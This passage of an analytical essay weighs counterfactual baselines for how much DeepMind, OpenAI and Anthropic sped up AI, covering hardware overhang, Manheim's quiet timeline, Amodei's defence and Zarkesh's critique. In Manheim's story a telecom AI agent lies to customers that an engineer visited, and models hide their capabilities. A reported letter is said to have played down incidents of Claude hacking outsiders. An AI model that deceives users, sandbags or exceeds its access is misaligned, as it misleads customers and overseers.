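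These figures are for a world that lacks only one product launch. OpenAI still exists, GPT-3 is already public and GPT-4 is months away, so the figures cannot be used to estimate what would happen in a world without the labs. Christiano argues more generally that OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's investment, Google's caution and the transformer cannot each explain most of the boom, because together they would explain far more than all of it. That is right for causes that work separately, but not for causes that only work together. If GPT-3 required both OpenAI's ambition and Microsoft's chips, removing either one would have prevented it, so both can have a large effect without double counting.

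Radford's work also matters differently in this baseline than it does for Christiano. It shows that fear of AI did not lead to GPT, but the baseline removes the organisation whatever its motives, so somebody at another company would have to have Radford's idea and get the chips to pursue it. Critics who stress how few people believed in scaling before it succeeded think this could have taken years.

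Taken together, the evidence suggests to me-

though others could weigh it differently-that a delay of two to five years for the first popular chatbot is more likely than either a few months or a decade.

### Manheim's quiet timeline

David Manheim's *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* is the most detailed description of a world without the labs, although it also removes the early movement that worried about AI. In Manheim's world, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, never talks to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to Hassabis or to Altman, and prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton never become worried. The story then runs as follows:

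- **Before 2020:** Neural networks still transform image recognition, but companies buy chips and refit data centres for them years later than they really did. Transformers come out of work on machine translation. Nobody talks about general intelligence or about making models ever larger.
- **2021:** Cloud companies sell raw language models, somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-3, as one more service. They see little reason to pay for training on human preferences, and leave their customers to deal with offensive output.
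- **2023:** The models spread without growing much. Hobbyists train larger ones on stolen data and get much better results, but they run out of money. Over the next couple of years the big firms quietly take up the idea.
- **2025:** Companies reach the scale of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. A telecom company's AI agent learns to close complaints by telling customers that an engineer has already visited. Companies respond to such failures with dashboards.
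- **2026:** Models as large as GPT-4 cost a few million dollars to train, where the original cost a hundred million or more. A few labs start to study how to give AI systems reliable goals, because failures cost them money.
- **2027 and 2028:** Companies spend billions on models that run on the latest chips. Outsiders believe that progress has stalled, and nobody notices that the models are hiding what they can do. By the time safety looks urgent, AI systems already run much of logistics and finance.

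Going by these dates, the labs brought models of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scale forward by about three years each. Manheim writes that in 2028 his counterfactual world has mostly caught up with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario for the real world, which suggests that the gap is only about a year by the end.

Manheim calls this a story and not evidence. The steep finish depends on an assumption about the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In the story, the pandemic and European regulators push ASML into licensing its technology to Intel, Nvidia and others, so chipmakers can expand quickly once demand arrives. The absence of DeepMind or OpenAI does not make this licensing more likely. If ASML keeps its monopoly, the late starters have to wait for chips, and the finish is slower and later.

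The lack of safety work also comes largely from removing the early movement. If only the three companies are missing, Bostrom still publishes *Superintelligence* in 2014 and a few researchers still work on alignment. They have less influence over the companies that build AI, but nobody has to discover the problem from scratch in 2028.

A reader objected to Manheim that even without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, AI in 2025 would have been only six months to a year behind. Thinking machines were already a standard topic in philosophy courses and science fiction, and plenty of technologists wanted to build them. Manheim replied that people wrongly treat technology as predetermined, citing solar power, which the industry neglected for a couple of decades when there was little excitement or market pressure. The example shows that a feasible technology can go without funding for a long time. Language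 models may have been less likely to face such a delay, because they ran on chips that companies were already buying for other purposes.

### The hardware overhang

Those chips are the reason to expect that a late start would lead to a fast finish. People at OpenAI used this argument in the company's early years as a reason to move quickly. It works in four steps:

1. Chips get better and cheaper for reasons unconnected with language models, such as demand for video games.
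2. If nobody trains large models, the largest model that a company could afford grows every year, while the largest that anyone has trained hardly changes.
3. When somebody finds out that scale works, companies close the gap as fast as they can raise money and build data centres, which is faster than chips improve.
4. Models then pass quickly through levels of ability that would otherwise have taken years, and researchers have little time to study each one.

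*Steelmanning OpenAI's Short-Timelines Slow-Takeoff Goal* illustrates this with a scenario in which language models first appear when the hardware of 2030 is already available. If the argument is right, the labs made AI arrive earlier but advance more slowly after the first warning. Christiano would rather the training run for the first transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because companies that are already spending heavily have less room to increase their spending suddenly.

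There was certainly room for a large jump in scale in 2020. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, written that year, considered what would happen if somebody scaled up by a factor of a thousand. A government could in principle have afforded even the more extreme sums, since the Apollo programme took a share of the American economy that would be worth about $1 trillion today.

One supporter of the argument estimated that after a three-year halt to the largest training runs, the first new run would be about 32,000 times larger in effect. The estimate multiplies a factor of 64 from three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last, by 64 from better algorithms and 8 from companies' growing willingness to spend. But Nvidia has been taking about two years over each generation of its gaming chips, so three years would bring a factor of about 8 from hardware, not 64. The other two factors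 assume that algorithms keep improving and budgets keep growing at nearly full speed while nobody trains larger models.

*Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes two simple models of what happens after a delay. In one, progress catches up with the path it would have followed without the delay. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, and every later milestone is late by the full length of the delay. AI Impacts expects the truth to be somewhere in between. Full catch-up is unlikely because AI progress builds on earlier progress. Revenue from products pays for larger models, exciting results attract researchers, and engineers learn from each large training run how to do the next one.

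Chips are part of this feedback. Ellen points out that after ChatGPT, Microsoft built more data centres and Nvidia expanded production to fill them. Nvidia reported about $115 billion in sales to data centres in the year to January 2025, roughly ten times its gaming sales. So the labs used up spare chips and caused companies to make many more. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues more broadly that less demand from AI companies would mean less research on chips, fewer factories, less supporting infrastructure and fewer people entering the field. Many of these have to happen in order, so a late starter could not do them all at once.

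Altman's conduct has made some people doubt that he believed the overhang argument. He used it in February 2023 to explain why OpenAI preferred to move early, and later sought huge investments in new chip factories. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* calls the two "hard to square", since cheaper computing power speeds AI up without adding to anyone's understanding of it. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, treats the argument as an excuse that his chip plans showed to be hollow. This is a fair criticism of Altman, but the argument could still be sound even if he was insincere.

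Supporters of the argument reply that chips would have improved anyway. Nvidia sold graphics cards successfully long before anyone trained a large language model, and physical limits restrict how fast anyone can build factories, however high demand is. One safety researcher expects a world without the labs would still have had something close to Nvidia's best gaming card by 2023. Sooner or later somebody would have used such cards to show investors that scaling worked. Even if the labs gave the real world a ten-year head start, this researcher would expect the world without them to reach AGI less than four years after the real one.

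The reply makes it very likely that there would have been some overhang, but it is weaker evidence of how large the overhang would have been. A gaming card is only one part of a modern AI data centre, which also needs fast memory and equipment to link many thousands of chips. Companies developed much of this equipment for large models, and a late starter would have had to wait for it. The more the boom added to the supply of chips, the more the labs brought AGI forward, and the less credit they can claim for making the approach to it gradual.

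### Arrival date and warning time

In the comments on Ellen's essay, a defender of the labs conceded that GPT-3 clearly sped AI up without directly benefiting safety, but still thought it was better to have GPT-3 sooner. Ellen asked how this view accounted for the extra investment in chips, and admitted to not knowing how to model the effect. The defender agreed that the boom had sped up chip development, but argued that earlier language models still meant AI would arrive earlier and with a slower takeoff, meaning slower change in the final stage. They largely agreed that the labs had brought the arrival date forward, but disagreed about whether that date was what mattered.

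A person can care about when AGI arrives, or about how long the world has between a clear warning and that arrival. If the warning is the first chatbot that makes the public take AI seriously, the labs' effect on this interval is another subtraction:

extra warning time = acceleration of the warning − acceleration of AGI

The same labs can do badly on one measure and well on the other:

| View of a world without the labs | Warning brought forward | AGI brought forward | Extra warning time |
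|---|---|---|---|
| The safety researcher's guess, with a ten-year head start | 10 years | Less than 4 years | More than 6 years |
| Manheim's story | About 3 years | About 1 year | About 2 years |
| Progress resumes at its old rate after a delay of five years | 5 years | 5 years | None |

The delay in the last row is invented, and its length doesn't affect the result. The extra warning time would be negative if the chip boom brought AGI forward by more than the labs brought forward the first chatbot. Manheim's row probably understates the benefit as he sees it, because in his story nobody takes the early chatbots as a warning.

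Someone who cares only about the arrival date should conclude that the labs did harm in every row. How much harm they did depends on what people would have done with the extra years. Christiano notes that few people were doing anything to reduce the risk in 2018, so each week of delay would have helped little. People who see alignment mainly as a theoretical problem value those years more, since theorists can work without strong models to study. Ellen doubts that anyone can make AGI safe by either route, and would have wanted to use the time to stop its development.

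The defender in the exchange thinks useful safety work needs models resembling the dangerous ones, and so gives priority to the interval. *Steelmanning OpenAI's Short-Timelines Slow-Takeoff Goal* supports this by noting that, before language models, hardly anyone studying alignment expected powerful AI to take that form, so much of the earlier work may no longer apply. If most good research happens in the last few years before AGI, it matters little whether those years begin in 2022 or 2032.

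*Against “argument from overhang risk”* questions whether a late start would shorten the last years before superintelligence. If that final approach takes only about two years even when progress is smooth, a late starter would have to use up the whole overhang within months for researchers to lose much time with the strongest models. Shortages of chips, power and experienced engineers make that unlikely. The overhang argument is stronger if the years with weaker models, from GPT-3 onwards, also count as useful preparation. In those years governments set up institutes to test AI and the public learned what the technology could do. A world that started late would have had less time for both.

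## Baseline two: the same labs with different founders

In this baseline, companies of the same size as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic start in the same years with the same money. Their founders are as able as the real ones and want to build AGI just as much, but they give little thought to catastrophe.

This comparison leaves out most of the labs' effect on the pace of AI, because the imagined labs would have sped it up in much the same way. The imagined OpenAI has Microsoft's ten thousand chips in 2020 and strong reasons to train GPT-3 on them. The imagined Anthropic competes with it for customers from 2023. The estimated acceleration of any milestone will therefore be near zero unless the founders' fear itself changed the date, and a small estimate doesn't show that the labs failed to speed AI up. The comparison measures only how the founders' fear changed the companies' behavior, such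 as how long they tested models and how hard they raced.

This baseline should also remove only the founders' worry about AI, while keeping their ambition and their expectation that AI will become extremely powerful. That expectation gives people a reason to build AI as well as a reason to fear it. Without it, the founders would probably never have tried to build AGI, and we would again be comparing against a world without the labs.

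### Start-ups with commercial founders

Able researchers without much fear of AI existed, and several of them started companies between 2019 and 2023, mainly to sell products. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, Noam Shazeer of Character.AI, and Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar of Adept had all co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Arthur Mensch left DeepMind to found Mistral with two researchers from Meta.

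| Company | Founded | Early funding | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 2019 | $165 million in 2021 and 2022 | Sells models to businesses and is merging with a German company |
| Character.AI | 2021 | $150 million in 2023 | Its founders went back to Google in 2024 |
| Adept | 2022 | $415 million in 2022 and 2023 | Amazon hired its chief executive and much of its staff in 2024 |
| Mistral | 2023 | About €490 million in 2023 | Europe's leading developer of language models |
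| Anthropic, for comparison | 2021 | $704 million in 2021 and 2022 | One of the world's leading developers |

Shazeer and his co-founder, Daniel De Freitas, had built a chatbot at Google and left after the company declined to release it. They released their own to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Millions of people used it to talk to invented characters, but the launch did not prompt a code red at Google. Less than two years later, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license the technology and rehire the founders. Adept wanted to build agents that operate office software. When its leaders left for Amazon, the company said its original plan would have required too much effort on raising money for ever larger models.

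Cohere has lasted by staying out of the most expensive part of the race. Its revenue reached $240 million in 2025, and investors valued it at $7 billion that September (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). Its products include models for search, translation and converting documents into a form that AI agents can read. Aleph Alpha, with which it has agreed to merge, builds small models for companies and government agencies.

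Mistral has come closest to the leading labs. Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026) reports that it raised the money in September 2026 at a valuation above €21 billion, nearly double the previous one. The next month it introduced Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral trained it in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors in its own data centres. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it the best model from outside the United States and China. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, explains that it still came behind open models (ones anyone can download) from four Chinese companies. Mistral can do well commercially without having the strongest model. According to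 Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, it is selling to businesses that worry about losing access to closed models, and such customers may accept a weaker model.

None of the four companies reached the frontier, the level of the strongest models anywhere. This doesn't show that only people who feared AI could have built the leading labs, because the companies differed from those labs in other ways too. All four started years after OpenAI, and Cohere, Character.AI and Adept raised less early money than Anthropic. Mistral was well funded but only started in 2023, after ChatGPT. The four companies' founders also tended to lack the ambition of the labs' founders as well as their fear. Mensch said in 2024 that he did not believe in AGI, and compared talk of it to talk of creating God.

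DeepSeek fits the baseline better. Liang Wenfeng, a Chinese hedge fund manager, founded it in 2023 with his fund's money. He said openly that he wanted to build AGI, and had said little in public about catastrophe when R1 came out. So by 2023 at least one founder had the ambition and the money without the fear of catastrophe, although he could copy methods that other companies had already proven. Such a founder is much harder to name for 2010 or 2015, when few people took AGI seriously enough to start a company. Many of those who did had come across the idea through writers who also warned about it.

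### Money and talent that came for the mission

A commercial founder might also have had trouble raising the labs' early money. Jaan Tallinn, who had backed DeepMind partly out of concern about AI, led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a second round of $580 million in 2022, and his companies put up most of it. Over the same two years, Cohere raised less than a quarter of Anthropic's total from ordinary investors.

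The gap would probably have been smaller for a commercial version of Anthropic. Its founders had built GPT-3, and investors would have funded them for that record whatever their views on extinction risk. The $415 million Adept raised shows that investors would back a strong team, but $350 million of it came after ChatGPT, when investors were eager to fund AI companies. In 2021 the mission was likely worth a few hundred million dollars to Anthropic. It soon mattered less for fundraising, since Google and Amazon had commercial reasons for the billions they invested from 2023.

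The evidence on talent comes mostly from people with a stake in the answer. Amodei writes in his November essay that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because the company was known for some particular responsible practice. Zarkesh, now a critic, joined in 2024 largely because he thought the founders sincerely wanted to protect the world. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* is a farewell essay by a researcher who had spent about seven years at a foundation that funds AI safety work, trying to work out what to think about AI. That researcher seems unlikely to have moved to a company that sold document search.

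These examples make it very likely that the mission brought Anthropic some people whom money alone would not have attracted, but they don't show how much the company would have lost without those people. A commercial Anthropic would have hired others for those jobs, and Character.AI and Adept had no difficulty attracting some of the best engineers in the field.

This baseline gives the imagined founders money and staff that the real ones got partly because of their fear. One way to handle this is to keep the money and staff the same, which makes the comparison artificial but isolates the effect of the founders' conduct. The other is to let money and staff depend on the motive, so that the imagined Anthropic starts out smaller and slower, perhaps somewhere between Cohere and the real company. In that version, the motive caused part of the acceleration, because it helped raise the money for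 the early chips. Critics who say that worrying about AI backfired usually have the second version in mind, while most of the argument about how Anthropic behaves fits the first.

### Amodei's list of costly decisions

The fullest recent defence of the motive came in October 2026, after the press published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to Congress. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year that seemed at odds with its mission. Amodei replied at length on X. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, counts nine decisions that Amodei said had cost Anthropic commercially while making AI safer. In the order in which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises them, they are:

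1. helping to pass SB 53, a California law on AI safety
2. blocking biological questions so strictly that biologists joke about it
3. delaying the general release of Mythos, its strongest family of models
4. publishing a policy essay by Amodei on rapid AI progress
5. clashing with the American Department of War
6. supporting limits on exports of advanced chips
7. refusing to sell to companies controlled from China
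8. publishing long reports on its models and their risks
9. giving 5 percent of its stock to a fund for public benefit

Each decision on the list is evidence that the safety motive mattered only if founders without it would have decided differently. The refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies is good evidence because it gives up revenue. Support for export controls is weaker evidence because the controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Amodei acknowledged that a suspicious reader could find an ulterior motive for every decision on the list. Mowshowitz doesn't believe there were any schemes and accepts that the costs were substantial, but he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some unknown to the public, forced Anthropic's decision. If he is right, founders who weren't worried about safety might have had to make the same decisions in those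 cases.

The Mythos delay is the most informative item because it comes with dates. Anthropic had the first of these models in February 2026 and made them generally available in June, once it had better safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence had access. Amodei wrote that the delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

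Mistral, which has commercial founders, moved much faster with Large 4. It opened a public preview on October 6 and planned to test the model for about three weeks with developers, security specialists and governments before publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It published them later that month, and they can't be recalled from anyone who has downloaded them. In its announcement, Mistral advertised the model's strength in coding and cybersecurity.

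Much of the difference between four months and three weeks could come from the models rather than the companies' motives. Mythos was ahead of its rivals, while people could already download several Chinese models stronger than Large 4, so Mistral's release probably added less danger. A proper comparison would need a company that wasn't worried about safety but had a model as capable as Mythos. Such a company might have waited too, if only to avoid lawsuits over crimes committed with its model.

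Delaying a release also does not necessarily delay research. Anthropic could use Mythos for its own work from February, so withholding it from customers for four months need not have set back the next model. The public benefited from the delay if defenders used those months to fix security flaws. They did not have very long, since by October Anthropic reported that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting such flaws.

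An earlier decision shows the effect on a milestone more clearly. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but kept it private, partly to avoid starting a race. If unworried founders would have released it in August, and it would have caught on as ChatGPT did in November, then the actual founders' fear delayed the first hugely popular chatbot by three months. Even this estimate may credit Anthropic with too much delay, because Character.AI launched a good chatbot that September without starting a boom.

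### How one company's caution might spread

A few months' delay at one company would matter little on its own. Amodei's larger claim for the Race to the Top is that Anthropic's conduct changes what other companies do, because they can copy its published methods and have to compete with it for staff. He adds in his November essay that public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the whole industry.

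Amodei gives the most detail about staff. When a candidate accepts a job at his company because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He thinks people underestimate the effect because it happens quietly and in many separate decisions. Even a company that isn't in the lead can have some of this influence, he adds.

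Amodei is well placed to see this, though he also has an interest in believing it. The best public evidence concerns safety frameworks, which are written policies that tie stronger safeguards to stronger models. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The order fits his account, but the British government had asked leading companies for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023, so rivals had another reason to write them. Records of why managers at OpenAI and Google adopted their frameworks would help separate the two explanations.

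Four of the nine items on Calvin's list concern speed: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26 percent of AI development tasks. Amodei called these ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown. Commercial founders without safety worries would have done such things too, so the four items make no difference to this comparison, although they count heavily against Anthropic if the alternative is no Anthropic.

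Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it could not show that its models were safe enough, and it wrote a second, weaker framework alongside its main policy. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility. Unworried founders would probably never have promised to pause, so breaking the promise made Anthropic no worse on this point than the same lab would have been under them. This comparison doesn't answer Calvin's criticism, because he was asking whether Anthropic lives up to its own claims.

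Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better: the draft bill, a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Purely commercial founders would also want to be first, but they would not need to describe this as a safety measure.

### Zarkesh's case that the motive made Anthropic race harder

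Shaya Zarkesh thinks this way of reasoning did serious harm. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a team that built tools for its researchers, and left in the late summer of 2026. The letter he wrote to former colleagues at the end of November gives the clearest account of how sincere concern could make a company go faster.

The reasoning starts with a belief that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to use powerful AI well. Anyone who believes this has an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead. Slowing down then looks like letting worse people shape the future, so a safety measure that might lose the company its lead needs a very strong justification. The reasoning also depends on distrust, because racing against OpenAI would be harder to justify if OpenAI turned out to be fairly responsible. That gives Anthropic's staff a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. Zarkesh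 found that this reasoning had influenced him. People who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work might be harmful, and he did not see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left.

He uses this to explain how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first, the company was unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually it came to want progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Zarkesh also blames competition for the loss of the pause commitment and for a reversal over customer data. Anthropic had planned to end an arrangement that let business customers have their data deleted, but it gave up the plan.

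The commercial start-ups offer some support for this mechanism. A founder who wants profit can weigh the cost of staying in the race against the likely return, but one who thinks humanity's future depends on the lead has no obvious point at which to stop. The founders of Character.AI and Adept took good offers when the cost became too high. But they may have left because they were short of money, and with Anthropic's budget, which this baseline gives them, they might have kept racing too.

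Zarkesh names three channels through which Anthropic accelerated AI:

- It advanced the frontier with its own models.
- It helped China to catch up through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.
- It put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement.

All three channels may well be real, but most of their effect would remain with different founders. Any company of Anthropic's size would have advanced the frontier. Chinese developers can distil any good model whose outputs they can obtain, and founders without Anthropic's worries about China might have sold them access. The third channel depends more on the founders' motives if Anthropic has pursued self-improvement harder than profit alone would justify. But a commercial company would also clearly value software that does its researchers' work.

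Zarkesh's other complaint fits this baseline better. He argues that Anthropic's hostile views of its competitors and of China have hindered national and international agreements on safety, and he finds this more worrying than the acceleration. Commercial rivals distrust one another too, but they can sign an agreement when it is in their interest. People who believe that only their own company is fit to lead will find fault with nearly any agreement that might make it lose the lead. The faults will often be real, because every method of pacing AI has some. His example is OpenAI's decision to publish figures on how well its models predict text, which are normally kept secret, as a possible basis for an agreed speed limit. He calls this an olive branch, but grants that the measure is rough and that OpenAI may have chosen it because it suits OpenAI.

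He also credits Anthropic with setting precedents for safety and openness, publishing valuable alignment research, working with politicians on regulation and doing an enormous amount to make people aware of the risks. More recently, it let outside evaluators work inside the company, delayed training its next model and moved many researchers from capabilities to safety. A commercial twin probably wouldn't have done most of this, so Zarkesh's own letter contains some of the better evidence that the motive improved Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter (Faisal, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*).

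A third possibility is that the founders' beliefs made little difference in either direction. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that new technologies develop in whatever direction is most profitable unless regulation changes the incentives. He points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown while it was winning the race, after two profitable quarters and with a share sale on the way. Financial incentives explain the chip deals and the weakened promises quite well, but not why Anthropic kept Claude private in 2022 or turned away Chinese customers. The founders' concern about safety probably delayed some releases by a few months and made Anthropic more open about risk. Its effect on how hard the companies race is much less certain, and could outweigh those benefits if Zarkesh is right about cooperation.

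### Better than a careless lab, or better than no lab

Amodei and Zarkesh both use evidence about motive to judge the effect of Anthropic's existence. Amodei's theory is that Anthropic makes the risk from AI lower than it would be "if we didn't exist", but the nine decisions show at most that the company is more careful than it would be under other founders. Zarkesh is no longer confident that the world is better off because Anthropic exists, but his account of altruistic racing shows at most that the company is more dangerous than it would be if its founders weren't worried about AI. Neither comparison shows what would have happened without Anthropic, because its researchers, chips and customers would have gone elsewhere.

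The two comparisons can easily lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company with Anthropic's money and talent but careless founders would bring AGI forward by twelve months, and that the caution of Anthropic's actual founders reduces this to eight. Anthropic then delays AGI by four months compared with the same company under careless founders, but brings it forward by eight months compared with no company at all. A critic who cares only about when AGI arrives could admire everything on Amodei's list and still wish that nobody had founded Anthropic.

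The baseline is most useful to people who can influence who runs a lab but not whether it exists. An investor choosing between two founding teams in a crowded market and a board choosing a chief executive are both in roughly that position. A donor in 2015 who could have stopped OpenAI from starting would instead have needed to know what Google would do without it.

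## Baseline three: Google holds the field alone

In this baseline, Google buys DeepMind in 2014, as it did in reality, but nobody founds OpenAI in 2015 or Anthropic in 2021. Google has two strong research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, and more computing power for AI than anyone else. No well-funded rival is trying to build AGI.

OpenAI's founders made this comparison, but they thought mainly about who would control AGI, while their later critics ask when it will arrive. A world with only Google could easily be better for timing and worse for control, or the reverse.

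### The founders' fear of Google

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email of May 25, 2015, in which Altman told Musk he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, might begin a Manhattan Project for AI. In June, he proposed that a nonprofit build the first general AI and use it to give individuals more power, because a future with widely spread AI seemed the safest.

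Altman argues in his email that AI will happen anyway because nobody can stop it. He treats the arrival date as settled and asks only who gets there first, so a new lab appears not to change the date. But a technology that nobody can stop can still arrive five years sooner or later, depending on how many people work on it. The critics' charge is entirely about this difference in timing, which Altman didn't consider in the email.

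The founders' later messages show how seriously they took Google. In November 2015 Musk wanted to announce $1 billion of funding because $100 million would look hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a huge counteroffer and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years.

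Google had a real advantage in computing power. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips researchers use to train neural networks. He put Facebook's research lab at 15,000 to 20,000, while OpenAI had 600.

That September, the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that Musk would control at first. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal fight with him, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They wrote that, for the same reason, it was a bad idea to build a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. Musk stopped funding them that day. In January 2018 he told them that OpenAI was heading for "certain failure relative to Google". By December he put its chance of mattering at zero unless it changed dramatically and raised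 billions of dollars a year.

These emails are strong evidence of what the founders believed, since they wrote most of them in private and long before any lawsuit. The emails are much weaker evidence about Google, because Musk was guessing at DeepMind's progress from outside, and DeepMind did not come close to AGI in the time he predicted. If Google was in less of a hurry than the founders feared, the danger they wanted to prevent was also further away.

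### What the 2026 trial did and did not settle

Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit he had given about $38 million to. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and the founders told the story again under oath.

Musk traced OpenAI to an argument with Google co-founder Larry Page. He testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans (Reuters, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, 2026). Musk then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and settled on an open-source nonprofit. He told the jury that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent, and "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Elon Musk takes stand in trial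 vs. Sam Altman*, 2026).

Altman testified that he and his co-founders did not think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). He almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead that trying looked hopeless. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) also reports that Sutskever turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed in pretrial testimony that Google was by far the dominant company in machine learning around 2015 (quoted in PC Gamer).

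The two sides disagreed about how much control Musk wanted. Altman said that Musk first suggested taking 90 percent of the shares and never asked for less than a majority (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). Musk conceded that he had sought a majority and four of seven board seats, but said that new shareholders would have diluted his stake over time (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*).

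On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk announced an appeal. The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit (The Decoder, 2026). They did not decide whether the founders had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or had broken any such promise. They also did not rule on the claim that Microsoft had helped break it, or on OpenAI's defence that Musk had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

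The founders' fear of Google is well established. Both sides in the case between Musk and OpenAI testified to it under oath, and the emails of 2015 and 2016 support them. OpenAI's lawyer used it against Musk, arguing that he had cared about beating Google and not about nonprofit status. But no witness could establish what Google would have done without a rival. Page's remark about extinction is Musk's recollection, and Musk now runs a competitor to Google.

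### Why Google alone might have been slower

Google had a capable chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT. In January 2020 its researchers described Meena, which could talk about nearly any subject, but the company kept it private while it weighed the risks. In May 2021 it demonstrated a successor, LaMDA, which it also kept private. Shazeer and De Freitas, who had built the chatbot, pressed for a release. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives told them that the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. In April 2022 Google described PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. It did not offer PaLM to customers either. That August it began to let small groups of Americans try LaMDA under tight restrictions.

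Some of this caution was commercial. Shortly after ChatGPT came out, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean told a staff meeting that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. People trust a search engine to be right. A chatbot's reply also cost far more to produce than a page of search results, and left less room for advertisements.

Then the company changed course within weeks. The New York Times reported that Google planned more than twenty new AI products for 2023 and a "green lane" to speed up their ethical review. Google opened Bard, which ran on a small version of LaMDA, to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch. In April it merged Google Brain with DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge.

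This is some of the best evidence in the dispute. Google had the same technology in October 2022 as in January 2023. The difference was that a rival's product had suddenly become popular, so ChatGPT very likely brought Google's own release forward. It is harder to tell by how much, because the restricted trial of LaMDA suggests that Google was already moving slowly towards a release, and DeepMind was considering a private test of its own chatbot, Sparrow, for 2023. Google also kept training larger models, such as PaLM, while it held back products. Without OpenAI, the public might have waited years longer for a chatbot, while research inside Google slowed down much less.

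Hassabis has said he would have liked a slower path. He told Time, in an interview published in January 2023, that he was against moving fast and breaking things. In 2025 he told the Guardian that if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the lab longer, with more projects like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes him, in the years when Musk feared him most, as mainly interested in curing diseases and scientific discovery.

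His record with AlphaFold makes this believable, though it is easy to say after a competitor has forced Google to move faster. He also did not run Google. DeepMind spent years asking Google for more independence, and Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it. Without OpenAI, Google's senior executives would still have decided when to turn research into products.

Economic theory gives a reason to expect those executives to wait. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because part of what the monopolist earns from the new product replaces what it was already earning from the old one:

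monopolist's gain = profit with the new product − profit from the old product

A newcomer has no existing profit to subtract from what a new product would earn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google earns 60 a year from search and would earn 70 from search with a chatbot.

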